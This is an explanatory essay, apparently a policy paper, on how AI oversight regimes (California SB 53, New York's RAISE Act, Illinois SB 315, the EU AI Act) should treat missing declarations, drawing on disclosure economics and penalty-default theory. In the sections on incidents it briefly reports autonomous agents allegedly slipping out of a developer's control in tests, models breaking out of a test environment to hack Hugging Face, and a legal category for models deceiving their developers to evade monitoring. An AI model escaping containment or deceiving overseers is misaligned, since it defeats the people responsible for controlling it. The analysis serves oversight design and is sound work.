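# How AI oversight regimes should treat silence: undeclared deployments, missing safety cases and unreported incidents

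## What silence can mean to an overseer

AI oversight means checking whether the people who build and run AI systems follow the rules that apply to them and keep their promises. The overseer may be a state agency, a regulator such as the European Union's AI Office, an outside evaluator, or a nonprofit that grades developers. Few overseers can see far inside a developer, so most of what they know about a model (how much computing power went into it, the results of its safety tests, what went wrong with it last month) comes from the company that made it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's AI safety law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it makes government bodies responsible for verifying their claims. If a company sends nothing, the overseer has no claims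 to verify but must still decide how to treat the company.

A *declaration* is a statement a regime asks for about a system's status, safeguards, risks or incidents. *Silence* is the absence, for any reason from a lost email to a cover-up, of a declaration that was due or that someone could have made. A *finding* is an overseer's recorded conclusion that somebody broke a rule or a promise. A *default rule* determines how the overseer treats a case when no declaration has arrived.

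### Three histories behind an empty record

A developer can have no findings against it, and so look good on paper, for three different reasons: nothing went wrong, something went wrong but nobody looked, or something went wrong and the people who knew about it told nobody.

Silence can mean that the overseer isn't looking, as in New York City. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law on the automated tools that employers use in hiring. The state comptroller audited that enforcement in December 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to Braidwood (2026), the chief executive of GLACIS, 75 percent of the calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline went to the wrong place. We can therefore infer very little about employers from a low number of complaints under that law.

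Silence can mean that a company knows about incidents but has not disclosed them. California's attorney general alleged this in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that autonomous agents had slipped out of its control during tests more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those cases public. These are allegations, and public disclosure is not the same as reporting to a regulator. If the figures are right, though, anyone who relied on the company's public statements to count incidents missed about two in three.

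The more likely an overseer is to hear of incidents, the more an empty record should reassure them. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 50 have one reportable incident in a year and 50 have none. An overseer who hears of 90 percent of incidents ends the year with 55 empty records, 5 of which (9 percent) belong to developers that had an incident. An overseer who hears of only 10 percent ends the year with 95 empty records, 45 of which (47 percent) belong to such developers. Before seeing any records, the second overseer would have put a developer's chance of having had an incident at 50 percent, so an empty record lowers that estimate by only three points. In general, if a share *p* of developers has an incident and the overseer hears of each with probability *d*, the share of empty records that belong to developers with an incident is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

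This will soon be a practical problem in California. The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report, starting January 1, 2027, with anonymized, aggregated information about the AI incidents it has reviewed. If the first report covers few incidents, readers will not be able to tell from the count alone which of the three histories produced it.

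### What goes undeclared

Some silences concern status, meaning that a developer has not said which rules or promises apply to it or its systems. Rules for AI usually apply only above a threshold. California's cover "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, so if a developer never discloses its training compute, outsiders have to guess whether it is covered. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in a yearly review of these definitions, whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered. A smaller version of the problem arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The company running an agent may publish a list of forbidden actions without saying whether its software blocks those actions or only records them.

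Safety evidence can also be missing. Its fullest form is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might release a model without one, or without any risk assessment at all. This differs from a redaction, where readers at least know that something is missing. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full version for five years.

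Incidents can also go unreported. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share a defined class, the *critical safety incident*, with four members:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, where death or injury results
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident of certain kinds with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
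- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The last kind of silence occurs when an outside evaluator sends a company a questionnaire about its safety practices, and the company leaves some answers blank or never returns the form.

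### Who must tell what to whom

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, is the oldest of the three state laws and, as of December 2026, the only one in force. Large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and the large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents privately to the Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must privately send it summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their own models. The state may add more requirements, since Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draw up recommendations on matters including wider incident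 reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day, with some duties following a year later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes both as following the same core regulatory template as California's law. But the differences matter for silence. They appear in the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the engrossed bill (a stage before the signed act) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

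| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
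| Disclosure statement before a large developer may operate | None | Yes, with renewal every two years | Yes, with yearly renewal |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Highest civil penalty for a missing report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First yearly account of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
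| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | No |

Illinois's duty to publish a framework also does not start until 2028. Incident reporting starts on January 1, 2027, according to a timeline of the act by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. The engrossed bill sets no separate, later start date for that duty, though some accounts also give 2028.

The European Union's AI Act is much broader and has been phasing in since August 2024. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, and systems built into other products have until August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026). The start date for the AI Office's full enforcement role remained August 2, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery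 (2026). The part of the Act that now applies to silence is therefore the part on general-purpose models. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. A provider whose model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission of that fact and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Providers may sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

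Voluntary scorecards have no legal force. Nonprofit groups grade developers on what the developers have published, and often on their answers to a questionnaire, and then make the grades public. Developers choose what to tell the graders.

### Silence without a duty, and silence without knowledge

Silence is often legal. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require that someone has already been seriously harmed or, in one case, that damage has passed $1 billion. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that this triggered no disclosure rule and that OpenAI revealed it anyway. OpenAI could have stayed silent without breaching SB 53's reporting duties. The law also "encourages" but does not require reports about models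 below the frontier threshold. Treating such silence as an offence would punish people for obeying the law, but an overseer can still mark the matter as unknown.

Ordinary public talk falls outside the duties as well. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary of the act, objected that saying nothing is probably safer still. Others replied that companies can't avoid the subject altogether because the law requires frameworks and risk summaries. That seems right for the required documents, but it doesn't help with interviews and blog posts, which were the commenter's examples.

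Silence can also break the law without exposing a company to a fine. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue is too small to count as large, so if it fails to report an incident, it breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause. New York's act and the engrossed Illinois bill have the same gap.

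Ignorance is harder to deal with than concealment. California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline never starts for a company that never examines its logs, though that company may be breaking its own framework, which has to describe how it identifies incidents. New York and Illinois start the clock once the developer has learned enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That wording covers a company that has the evidence and declines to draw the conclusion, but not one that never collected the evidence. Outsiders can't tell deliberate silence from ignorance, so the definition of silence leaves out motive, which can still affect the penalty.

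### Four treatments, and the one nobody wrote down

Suppose a school asks every family to fill in a food allergy form before a class trip, and one form does not come back. The school can assume that the child has no allergies and hand over the same sandwich as everyone else's. This is a *favourable default*, where silence counts as compliance, exemption or consent. The school can instead assume the worst and pack a lunch without nuts, milk or egg. This is an *adverse default*, where the overseer proceeds as if the facts were unfavourable to the silent party. It can also write "unknown" beside the child's name. This is an *unresolved default*, which is neither a pass nor a failure and leaves the decision to whoever hands out lunch. Or the school can keep the child off the bus until the form arrives, which is an *entry bar*.

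An adverse default is often a *rebuttable presumption*, which the overseer treats as true until the party concerned proves otherwise. For example, a school might give a child a nut-free lunch until a parent writes to say that nuts are fine.

In New York and Illinois, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty for going without one is $1,000 a day. The developer must disclose its names, addresses, owners and contact people, but does not have to include anything about whether the model is safe.

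When a regime's drafters haven't considered silence, the default usually favours the company, because an office opens a file only when a document comes in. Without a file, nobody makes a finding, and anyone who later counts findings sees a company in good standing. SB 53 works this way in places. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing incident report, and he or she must first learn that there was an incident. The summaries of internal-use risk have the same weakness. The duty covers "any assessment" that a large developer makes, but the law does not require a *nil return*, a signed periodic statement that there was nothing to report. An overseer therefore can't tell from silence alone whether a company made no assessment or withheld one.

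Another part of the same statute does set a default for silence, and it goes against the silent party. California may designate a federal reporting standard as an acceptable substitute for its own, but a developer stays under the state's rule unless it declares that it intends to use the substitute.

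## Working out when silence is the cheapest choice

A company that owes an overseer a declaration can make an honest one, make a false one or say nothing. The default rule changes what each option costs, and a company that cares mostly about money will tend to choose the cheapest. An overseer can't count on companies to report honestly out of conscience or because they expect a leak. Many would, but the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reasons to work out which option costs least.

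### Pricing the three options

An honest declaration costs *H* = *c* + *f*, where *c* is the cost of preparing it (mostly staff time and lawyers) and *f* is the cost of what the disclosure leads to, such as an investigation or a delayed launch.

A company that stays silent can expect to lose *S* = *pP* + *D*, where *p* is the chance that the overseer detects the silence, *P* is the penalty if it does, and *D* is what the company loses by staying silent even if nobody ever learns what it withheld.

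A false declaration costs *L* = *c′* + *qF*, where *c′* is the cost of preparing the false version, *q* is the chance that the overseer detects the lie, and *F* is the penalty for lying.

Under a sound default, *H* is no greater than *S* and no greater than *L*.

In an invented case, a large developer in California has had a critical safety incident and is deciding whether to report it. Preparing the report would cost $200,000, and the consequences of what it reveals would cost another $500,000. The developer puts the chance of getting caught at 10 percent, and the penalty is SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Silent companies face no other consequences, so *D* is zero. Reporting would then cost $700,000, and the expected cost of silence would be 10 percent of $1 million, or $100,000.

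With the other figures fixed, silence stops being cheaper if *p* reaches 70 percent, *P* reaches $7 million or *D* reaches $600,000. The state could also lower the cost of honesty, for example with a shorter form (a lower *c*) or a promise to keep reports confidential (a lower *f*). But if it changed nothing else, it would have to cut *H* from $700,000 to $100,000.

This calculation slightly understates the cost of silence. An overseer who catches a silent company usually also learns what it was hiding, so the company pays *f* as well. Getting caught then costs $1.5 million, the expected cost of silence is $150,000, and the break-even chance of detection falls from 70 percent to about 47 percent. An office that relies on companies to report incidents would still find that rate hard to reach.

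Insiders can raise *p*. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who disclose violations of the act, and large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting them. Raising the penalty also helps, since the $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois would lower the break-even chance in the original calculation to 23 percent. Neither change does much about developers too small for SB 53's penalty clause. For them *P* is zero, so they would owe nothing under that clause even if the state were certain to catch them.

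### Weak detection

The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by *p*, the chance of detection, so a low *p* reduces the effect of any penalty. *D* doesn't depend on detection. The table holds the cost of honesty at $700,000 and shows what would make silence cost as much.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if *D* is zero | *D* needed if the penalty is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.4 million | $200,000 |
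| 10% | $7 million | $600,000 |
| 1% | $70 million | $690,000 |
| 0% | No penalty is enough | $700,000 |

As detection gets weaker, the necessary penalty grows without limit, while the necessary *D* never exceeds the cost of honesty. Legislatures rarely allow a $70 million fine for a missing form, and a court might well refuse to impose one. A $690,000 consequence is much easier to arrange. An overseer could inspect silent companies more often, a grader could give them zero points, or a regulator could delay their next product launch. Trade authorities similarly draw adverse inferences about companies that ignore their questions.

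*D* has to attach to a silence that the overseer can see. Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a safety framework, but an overseer can't spot a missing incident report this way, because most companies in most months have no incident and correctly send nothing. If California imposed a $600,000 consequence on every company that hadn't reported an incident this month, it would mostly hit companies with nothing to report. Requiring a nil return, a signed statement that there were no incidents, solves this problem because every company then owes a document on a known date and the overseer can count the missing ones. A company with an incident to hide then has to report it, accept *D*, or sign a statement that it knows to be false.

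The cost of lying therefore matters. Suppose that a false declaration in the California case also costs $200,000 to prepare, that the state would catch it 10 percent of the time, and that the penalty is again $1 million. Lying then costs $300,000. When *D* is zero, silence is still cheaper, at $100,000. But if the state adds a *D* of $600,000, silence and honesty both cost $700,000, and lying becomes the cheapest option. A company that would have stayed silent now has a reason to lie, and the overseer may be worse off, since a false record is harder to spot than a missing one. For lying to cost as much as honesty, the expected penalty *qF* would have to reach $500,000, which requires either a 50 percent chance of detection or a $5 million penalty.

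Unlike silence, a lie leaves a document behind. An investigator can compare a signed statement with the company's logs and ask the person who signed it what they knew. A signature therefore probably raises both *q* and *F*, but an overseer who relies on this has to check at least some declarations.

### The unravelling argument

So far, the regime has imposed *D*. Economists have a famous argument that the audience will impose it instead, because people will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, so almost everyone will speak. If this were generally true, a regime could forbid lying and leave disclosure to the companies.

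Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to explain why buyers assume the worst when a seller is silent. A box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many, the buyer can count them for free after the sale, and the law forbids lying, though the seller may be vague. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". If there were seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Sellers know this, so a seller with any apples in the box does best to state the exact number. Grossman deliberately chose a hard case for honesty, in which the seller has no competitors and no long-term relationship with buyers to protect.

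In a hypothetical market, many firms have quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an audience pays each firm what it believes that firm's quality to be.

1. At first everyone is silent, so the audience values each firm at the average, 0.5.
2. Every firm above 0.5 gains by proving its quality, and does so.
3. The firms that are still silent now average 0.25, so the audience lowers its valuation to 0.25.
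4. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by speaking. The silent average drops to 0.125, and so on towards zero.

In the end only the very worst firm has no reason to speak. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for "persuasion games", in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to give a decision-maker, such as a buyer or a regulator. Any seller can reveal everything, so no seller will accept less than full disclosure would bring. A buyer who understands the sellers' motives is right on average, so sellers as a group can't get more than their goods are worth. Since no seller gets less than that, none gets more either, and nothing that matters to the buyer stays hidden. Milgrom described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

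The argument depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs next to nothing and that the audience can check what is disclosed. Grossman's example of a claim that can't be checked is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", and an AI company's statement that it takes safety seriously can't be checked either. The buyer must also be able to tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledged that in his model the buyer can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

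The audience also has limited time to read. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer that has run fifty safety tests has an obvious incentive to report the most favourable results if its reader will look at only about five.

A sceptical buyer can pay less, but a regulator usually can't act on suspicion alone. California's attorney general, for example, may assume the worst about a silent developer and still have no violation to take to court. Unless the law attaches a consequence to that suspicion, *D* stays at zero however sceptical the regulator is.

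### Where unravelling stops

Suppose now that proving your quality costs something. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) introduced this kind of model, according to Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*. Keep quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and set the cost of disclosure at 0.1. A firm of quality *x* that discloses ends up with *x* − 0.1. If every firm below some threshold *t* stays silent, the silent firms average *t*/2, and that is what the audience pays each of them. A firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two, so:

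*t* − 0.1 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 0.2.

The bottom fifth of firms stay silent, and each receives 0.1. A firm at 0.15 would keep only 0.05 if it disclosed, so it stays silent. In general, the threshold for disclosing is twice the cost of disclosure, so at a cost of 0.5 no firm discloses.

Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can survive a positive disclosure cost when very bad outcomes are common enough, because the silent group then looks so bad that even mediocre firms will pay to leave it. When the same researchers studied earnings forecasts, they found that managers volunteered a substantial amount of bad news, which models with a fixed cost would rule out. Real firms vary in what disclosure costs them, and outsiders can't see these costs, so an overseer who sets *D* for the typical company will get it wrong for others.

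The other obstacle, not knowing whether a silent party has the facts, is harder for an overseer to remove. In the 1981 models, the audience knows that the seller has them. Milgrom suggested modelling the amount of data as random and impossible for the buyer to verify, but he didn't pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information even when its release wouldn't hurt the firm's future earnings. In his best-known answer, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails across a range of later models for the same reason.

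The threshold takes a few more lines this time. Disclosure is free again, but a share *n* of firms has no evidence about its own quality. All of these firms are silent, and their average quality is 0.5. Among the firms that have evidence, those below *t* hide it. They make up a share (1 − *n*)*t* of all firms and average *t*/2. The audience can't tell the two groups apart, so it pays every silent firm the average for both:

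[0.5*n* + (1 − *n*)*t*²/2] / [*n* + (1 − *n*)*t*]

A firm at the threshold would get *t* by disclosing, so this average must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives (1 − *n*)*t*² + 2*nt* − *n* = 0, and the positive solution is:

*t* = √*n* / (1 + √*n*)

The total share of silent firms is √*n*. If firms have evidence half the time, *n* is 0.5, *t* is about 0.41 and 71 percent of firms are silent. If they have it 90 percent of the time, *n* is 0.1, *t* is about 0.24 and 32 percent are silent.

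The share of silent firms that are hiding something changes even more, rising from 29 percent when half of all firms lack evidence to 68 percent when a tenth do. Even if just 1 percent of firms lack evidence, 10 percent of all firms stay silent, and nine in ten of those are hiding something. A small number of firms that honestly lack evidence can thus make it possible for a much larger number to hide what they know.

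Disclosure costs and a lack of evidence together keep more firms silent than either does alone. If disclosure costs 0.1 and half of all firms have no evidence, every firm below about 0.52 stays silent.

AI developers can easily claim to have no evidence wherever the law covers only the assessments they choose to make, as SB 53 does for internal-use risk. Requiring a specified test lowers *n*, because almost every developer will then have evidence and few can plausibly deny it.

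### A penalty that backfires

A heavier penalty for withholding information can lead to less disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who has a duty to disclose what they know about an asset but may break that duty. If the seller withholds information, there is a fixed probability that an investigator finds out after the sale. The seller then pays the buyer a multiple of the overpayment, which is the difference between what the buyer paid and what they would have paid with full information. Over a wide range of cases, sellers disclose less when this multiple is higher.

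This happens because buyers know they may collect damages later, so they will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. The damages don't cancel this effect because they shrink along with the overpayment. A seller who overcharges by very little expects to pay back very little, and still comes out ahead as long as expected damages stay below the overpayment. In the even-spread example with evidence half the time, if a seller who hides something expects to pay back half of the overpayment, the threshold for hiding rises from about 0.41 to about 0.45.

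*Damages and Materiality* (2024) qualifies this result. In its model, small charges for withholding reduce disclosure, but charges above a critical level increase it.

Dye's effect also depends on who receives the penalty money. Fines under SB 53 don't compensate the people who trusted a silent company, so they give nobody a reason to value its silence more highly. The effect could return if customers relied on insurance or lawsuits to cover their losses and therefore stopped asking questions.

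### Audiences that trust silence too much

All of these models assume that the audience reasons correctly about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a simple laboratory game in which senders held private information and receivers had to act with or without it.

Suppose a sender has a secret number from 1 to 5 and can either show it on a card or leave the card blank. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. If receivers treat a blank card as a 1, senders do better by showing any higher number. If receivers instead assume that a blank card is average and guess 3, senders with a 1 or a 2 will hide it. The true average behind the blank cards is then at most about 2, even if every sender with a 3, who gains nothing either way, also leaves the card blank.

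In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback, so withholding was a sensible response.

A few trusting people can keep a fair number of firms silent. In the earlier example, firms range in quality from 0 to 1, disclosure is free and every firm has evidence, so unravelling should be complete. But if half of the audience is trusting and values any silent firm at 0.5, the other half reasons correctly, and the price is the average valuation across the audience, every firm with quality below a third stays silent. If only a fifth of the audience is trusting, every firm below a sixth does.

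The point about feedback is worrying for AI oversight because a regulator or customer may wait years to learn what a silent developer knew, and may never learn it. Players can learn to distrust blank cards because they find out after every round what each one was hiding. A VoxEU column concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". An overseer could do that by investigating a random sample of silent companies each year and publishing the findings.

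### Voluntary and compulsory grade cards

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. This created a natural experiment in which, according to a research grant abstract on Grantome, restaurants could be subject to voluntary disclosure that nobody could verify, voluntary disclosure that customers could verify, or mandatory disclosure.

Leslie and Jin (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose after the cards appeared and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Before the cards, only about a quarter of the county's restaurants had hygiene worth an A. The effects of mandatory and voluntary display on hygiene differed by a statistically significant but quite small amount. This fits the unravelling argument that restaurants will mostly display a standard card without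 an order if customers can read and trust it. But Leslie and Jin offered another explanation, that restaurants under the voluntary system may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

They also reported a 20 percent drop in hospitalizations for food-borne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined that claim with more and better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that it doesn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, which made the later years look good by comparison. The same apparent effect showed up in Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. So the cards may not have made anyone healthier. The criticism concerns illness rather than inspection scores, so it doesn't affect the comparison of voluntary and mandatory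 display, which remains as uncertain as its authors admitted.

Restaurants are also close to the easiest case for an overseer. The county inspects them, so each one has a grade and can't claim not to know it. Putting a card in a window costs almost nothing, and customers who know the card can notice when it's missing. AI developers currently have no standard safety test that they all must take and no standard card to display, so the small difference in Los Angeles is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure would work for AI.

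### Defaults that make the informed party speak

If audiences won't reliably punish silence, rule-makers can do so deliberately. The best-known theory of how comes from contract law. Courts use default rules to fill gaps in contracts, and many of these rules supply what most parties would have agreed to. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a different kind, the *penalty default*, which a lawmaker sets against the better-informed party. That party can escape the rule by speaking up, which gives the other side information it lacked.

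The standard illustration is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft. The court held that the carrier didn't owe the mill its lost profits, since it had no notice that a delay would cause them. Under this rule, a miller who stands to lose a lot has a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. In the cost comparison, *c* is the trouble of telling the carrier, *f* is the higher charge, and *D* is the loss the miller bears after keeping quiet. Millers with little at stake will say nothing, and the carrier can infer from their silence that an ordinary delivery will do.

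The most direct criticism came from the legal scholar Eric Posner, who argued in 2006 that contract law contains no penalty defaults and that the supposed examples have other explanations. Ayres replied that penalty defaults do exist and should. An AI regime writes its own rules, so whether penalty defaults would work matters more than whether judges have used them.

One practical objection is that a penalty default does nothing useful if the silent party has never heard of it. A miller who doesn't know the rule in *Hadley* loses money, and the carrier learns nothing. Regulators can address this by announcing the default in advance and sending reminders, which is easier with a few dozen AI developers than with every miller in England.

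Parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they can't agree or don't yet know the answer. A harsh default for silence then pushes them to make a firmer statement than they can support. For example, a developer whose safety tests were ambiguous might feel forced to declare its model safe. The overseer can reduce this pressure by accepting "we tested this and don't know" as a declaration, if the developer shows what testing it did.

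Dye's model gives a rough idea of how much a harsh default harms innocent firms. Suppose an overseer treats every silent firm as having a quality of zero. Every firm with evidence of anything better will then disclose it, so the only silent firms left are those with no evidence, and their true average is 0.5. A rational buyer would notice this and start to pay them more, at which point firms with bad news would go quiet again. An overseer bound by a fixed rule can keep treating silence as zero, but this undervalues firms that have done nothing worse than fail to gather evidence. If half of all firms lack evidence, the rule undervalues 50 firms in every 100 by an average of 0.5. If a tenth lack it, the rule undervalues 10. An overseer who first makes sure that every firm has run the tests can therefore set a much harsher default while undervaluing few firms.

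## Choosing a default and the safeguards around it

A default rule is a guess about parties the overseer knows little about, and it can be wrong in two ways. A favourable default lets through silent parties who have something to hide, and an adverse default mistreats silent parties who don't. Let *r* be the share of silent parties with something to hide, *M* the harm of letting one of them through, and *W* the harm of treating an innocent party as a violator. An adverse default does less harm when *rM* is greater than (1 − *r*)*W*, which rearranges to:

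*r* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, an adverse default does less harm when more than 50 percent of silent firms are hiding something. In the even-spread market with free disclosure, that share was 29 percent when half of all firms lacked evidence, so a favourable default would do less harm. When only a tenth lacked evidence, the share was 68 percent, so an adverse default would do less harm. If letting a violator through does nine times as much harm as mistreating an innocent party, the threshold falls to 10 percent and the adverse default is better in both cases.

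This calculation treats *r* as fixed, although the rule affects who stays silent. It also leaves out unresolved defaults and entry bars, which avoid guessing.

### Favourable defaults

The main argument for a favourable default is that it's cheap. An authority that asked every small business in a country about its use of chatbots, and then chased the ones that didn't reply, would spend most of its budget on businesses with nothing important to report. A favourable default suits low-stakes cases, and cases where the overseer will learn of problems in another way, such as through customer complaints. It fails when the declaration is the only source of information, because the parties with the most to hide then get the same clean record as everyone else.

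When legislators have deliberately made silence count in an applicant's favour, it is usually the regulator's silence. The EU's Services Directive of 2006 covers businesses such as builders and estate agents. Under Article 13(4), if a business applies for a permit and hears nothing by the deadline, the law treats the permit as granted. The authority must publish the deadline in advance and can extend it only once. The period starts only when the application is complete, so a business cannot get a permit this way by submitting an incomplete form. Member states may set a different rule for overriding reasons of public interest, and the directive excludes healthcare, transport and financial services.

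The US rule for drug trials applies the same idea to something more dangerous. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal test results, manufacturing details and trial plan. It may start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". The company must then wait for the FDA to lift the hold, even if the agency misses its own deadline for answering. Silence is never enough to let a company sell a new drug, which requires express approval.

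The rule for trials is justified mainly because the company has already handed over its evidence, so the agency's silence follows a declaration rather than replacing one. The first trials of a drug also involve few people, usually 20 to 80. An ethics board has to approve them separately, and the FDA can stop them at any time. And delay harms patients who are waiting for treatments.

An AI regulator could similarly let a developer deploy a model 30 days after filing a safety case unless the regulator objected. An understaffed office could then no longer block every launch by doing nothing, but the 30 days might pass before anyone there had opened the file. The comparison also fails for models whose weights anyone can download, because the regulator cannot recall them with a hold order.

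### Unresolved defaults

Often an overseer can accurately record a silent party's status only as "unknown". The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly limits its yearly conclusions about nuclear safeguards to what it has been able to check. For countries that have given it wide access and about which it has completed its inquiries, it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Its conclusion for countries with narrower agreements covers only the *declared* material.

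Most readers are less careful than that. Many players in the laboratory game by Jin, Luca and Martin weren't sceptical enough about a blank card, and someone skimming a table of AI developers may well take "unknown" to mean "nothing wrong". An overseer can make this mistake less likely by publishing the unknowns next to the passes, as in "12 developers reported no incidents and 9 did not reply".

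The other weakness of an unresolved default is that a case can stay unknown indefinitely, which benefits a company with something to hide. An expiry date solves this. For example, the case might stay unknown for 60 days after the request and then move to an adverse default. An unresolved default therefore works best as a temporary measure, or as a permanent one where there is no duty to speak.

### Entry bars

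An entry bar prohibits an activity until the required document is in place. EU chemicals law keeps unregistered substances off the market, and British law bars offshore oil and gas installations from operating without an accepted safety case. The overseer only has to notice that the activity has started without the document, and doesn't have to guess what the silent party knows or catch it hiding anything. Entry bars suit activities that could do irreversible harm and that have a clear starting point. They can't do much about incidents, which happen after the activity starts.

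Regimes that bar undeclared deployments also need a way to stop them. New York's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement comes to $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. If the fine is the only consequence, a company can treat it as a fee for staying silent. A court order to stop operating, or a rule that cloud providers may not host an undeclared model, would come much closer to keeping undeclared models out of use.

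The regulator can also become the bottleneck. If it takes a year to read each file, honest companies are held up and press it to approve files without careful review. The drug trial rule deals with this by combining two defaults. A trial can't start until the company files, but once it has filed, the trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond in time.

### Comply or explain

Some rules let companies depart from them but not stay silent about whether they comply. Since the Cadbury report of 1992, companies listed in London have had to state whether they follow a code of good corporate governance and, where they don't, explain why. Because a company may depart from any provision that doesn't suit it, the code can be more demanding than a law that every company must follow.

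Many of the explanations were nearly empty. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that companies did not adequately explain over 60 percent of their departures from national codes. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often used standard phrases that could apply to almost any company. This is roughly what one would expect when the rule requires an explanation but nobody has the job of rejecting bad ones. The system leaves that to shareholders, who may not care as long as profits are good.

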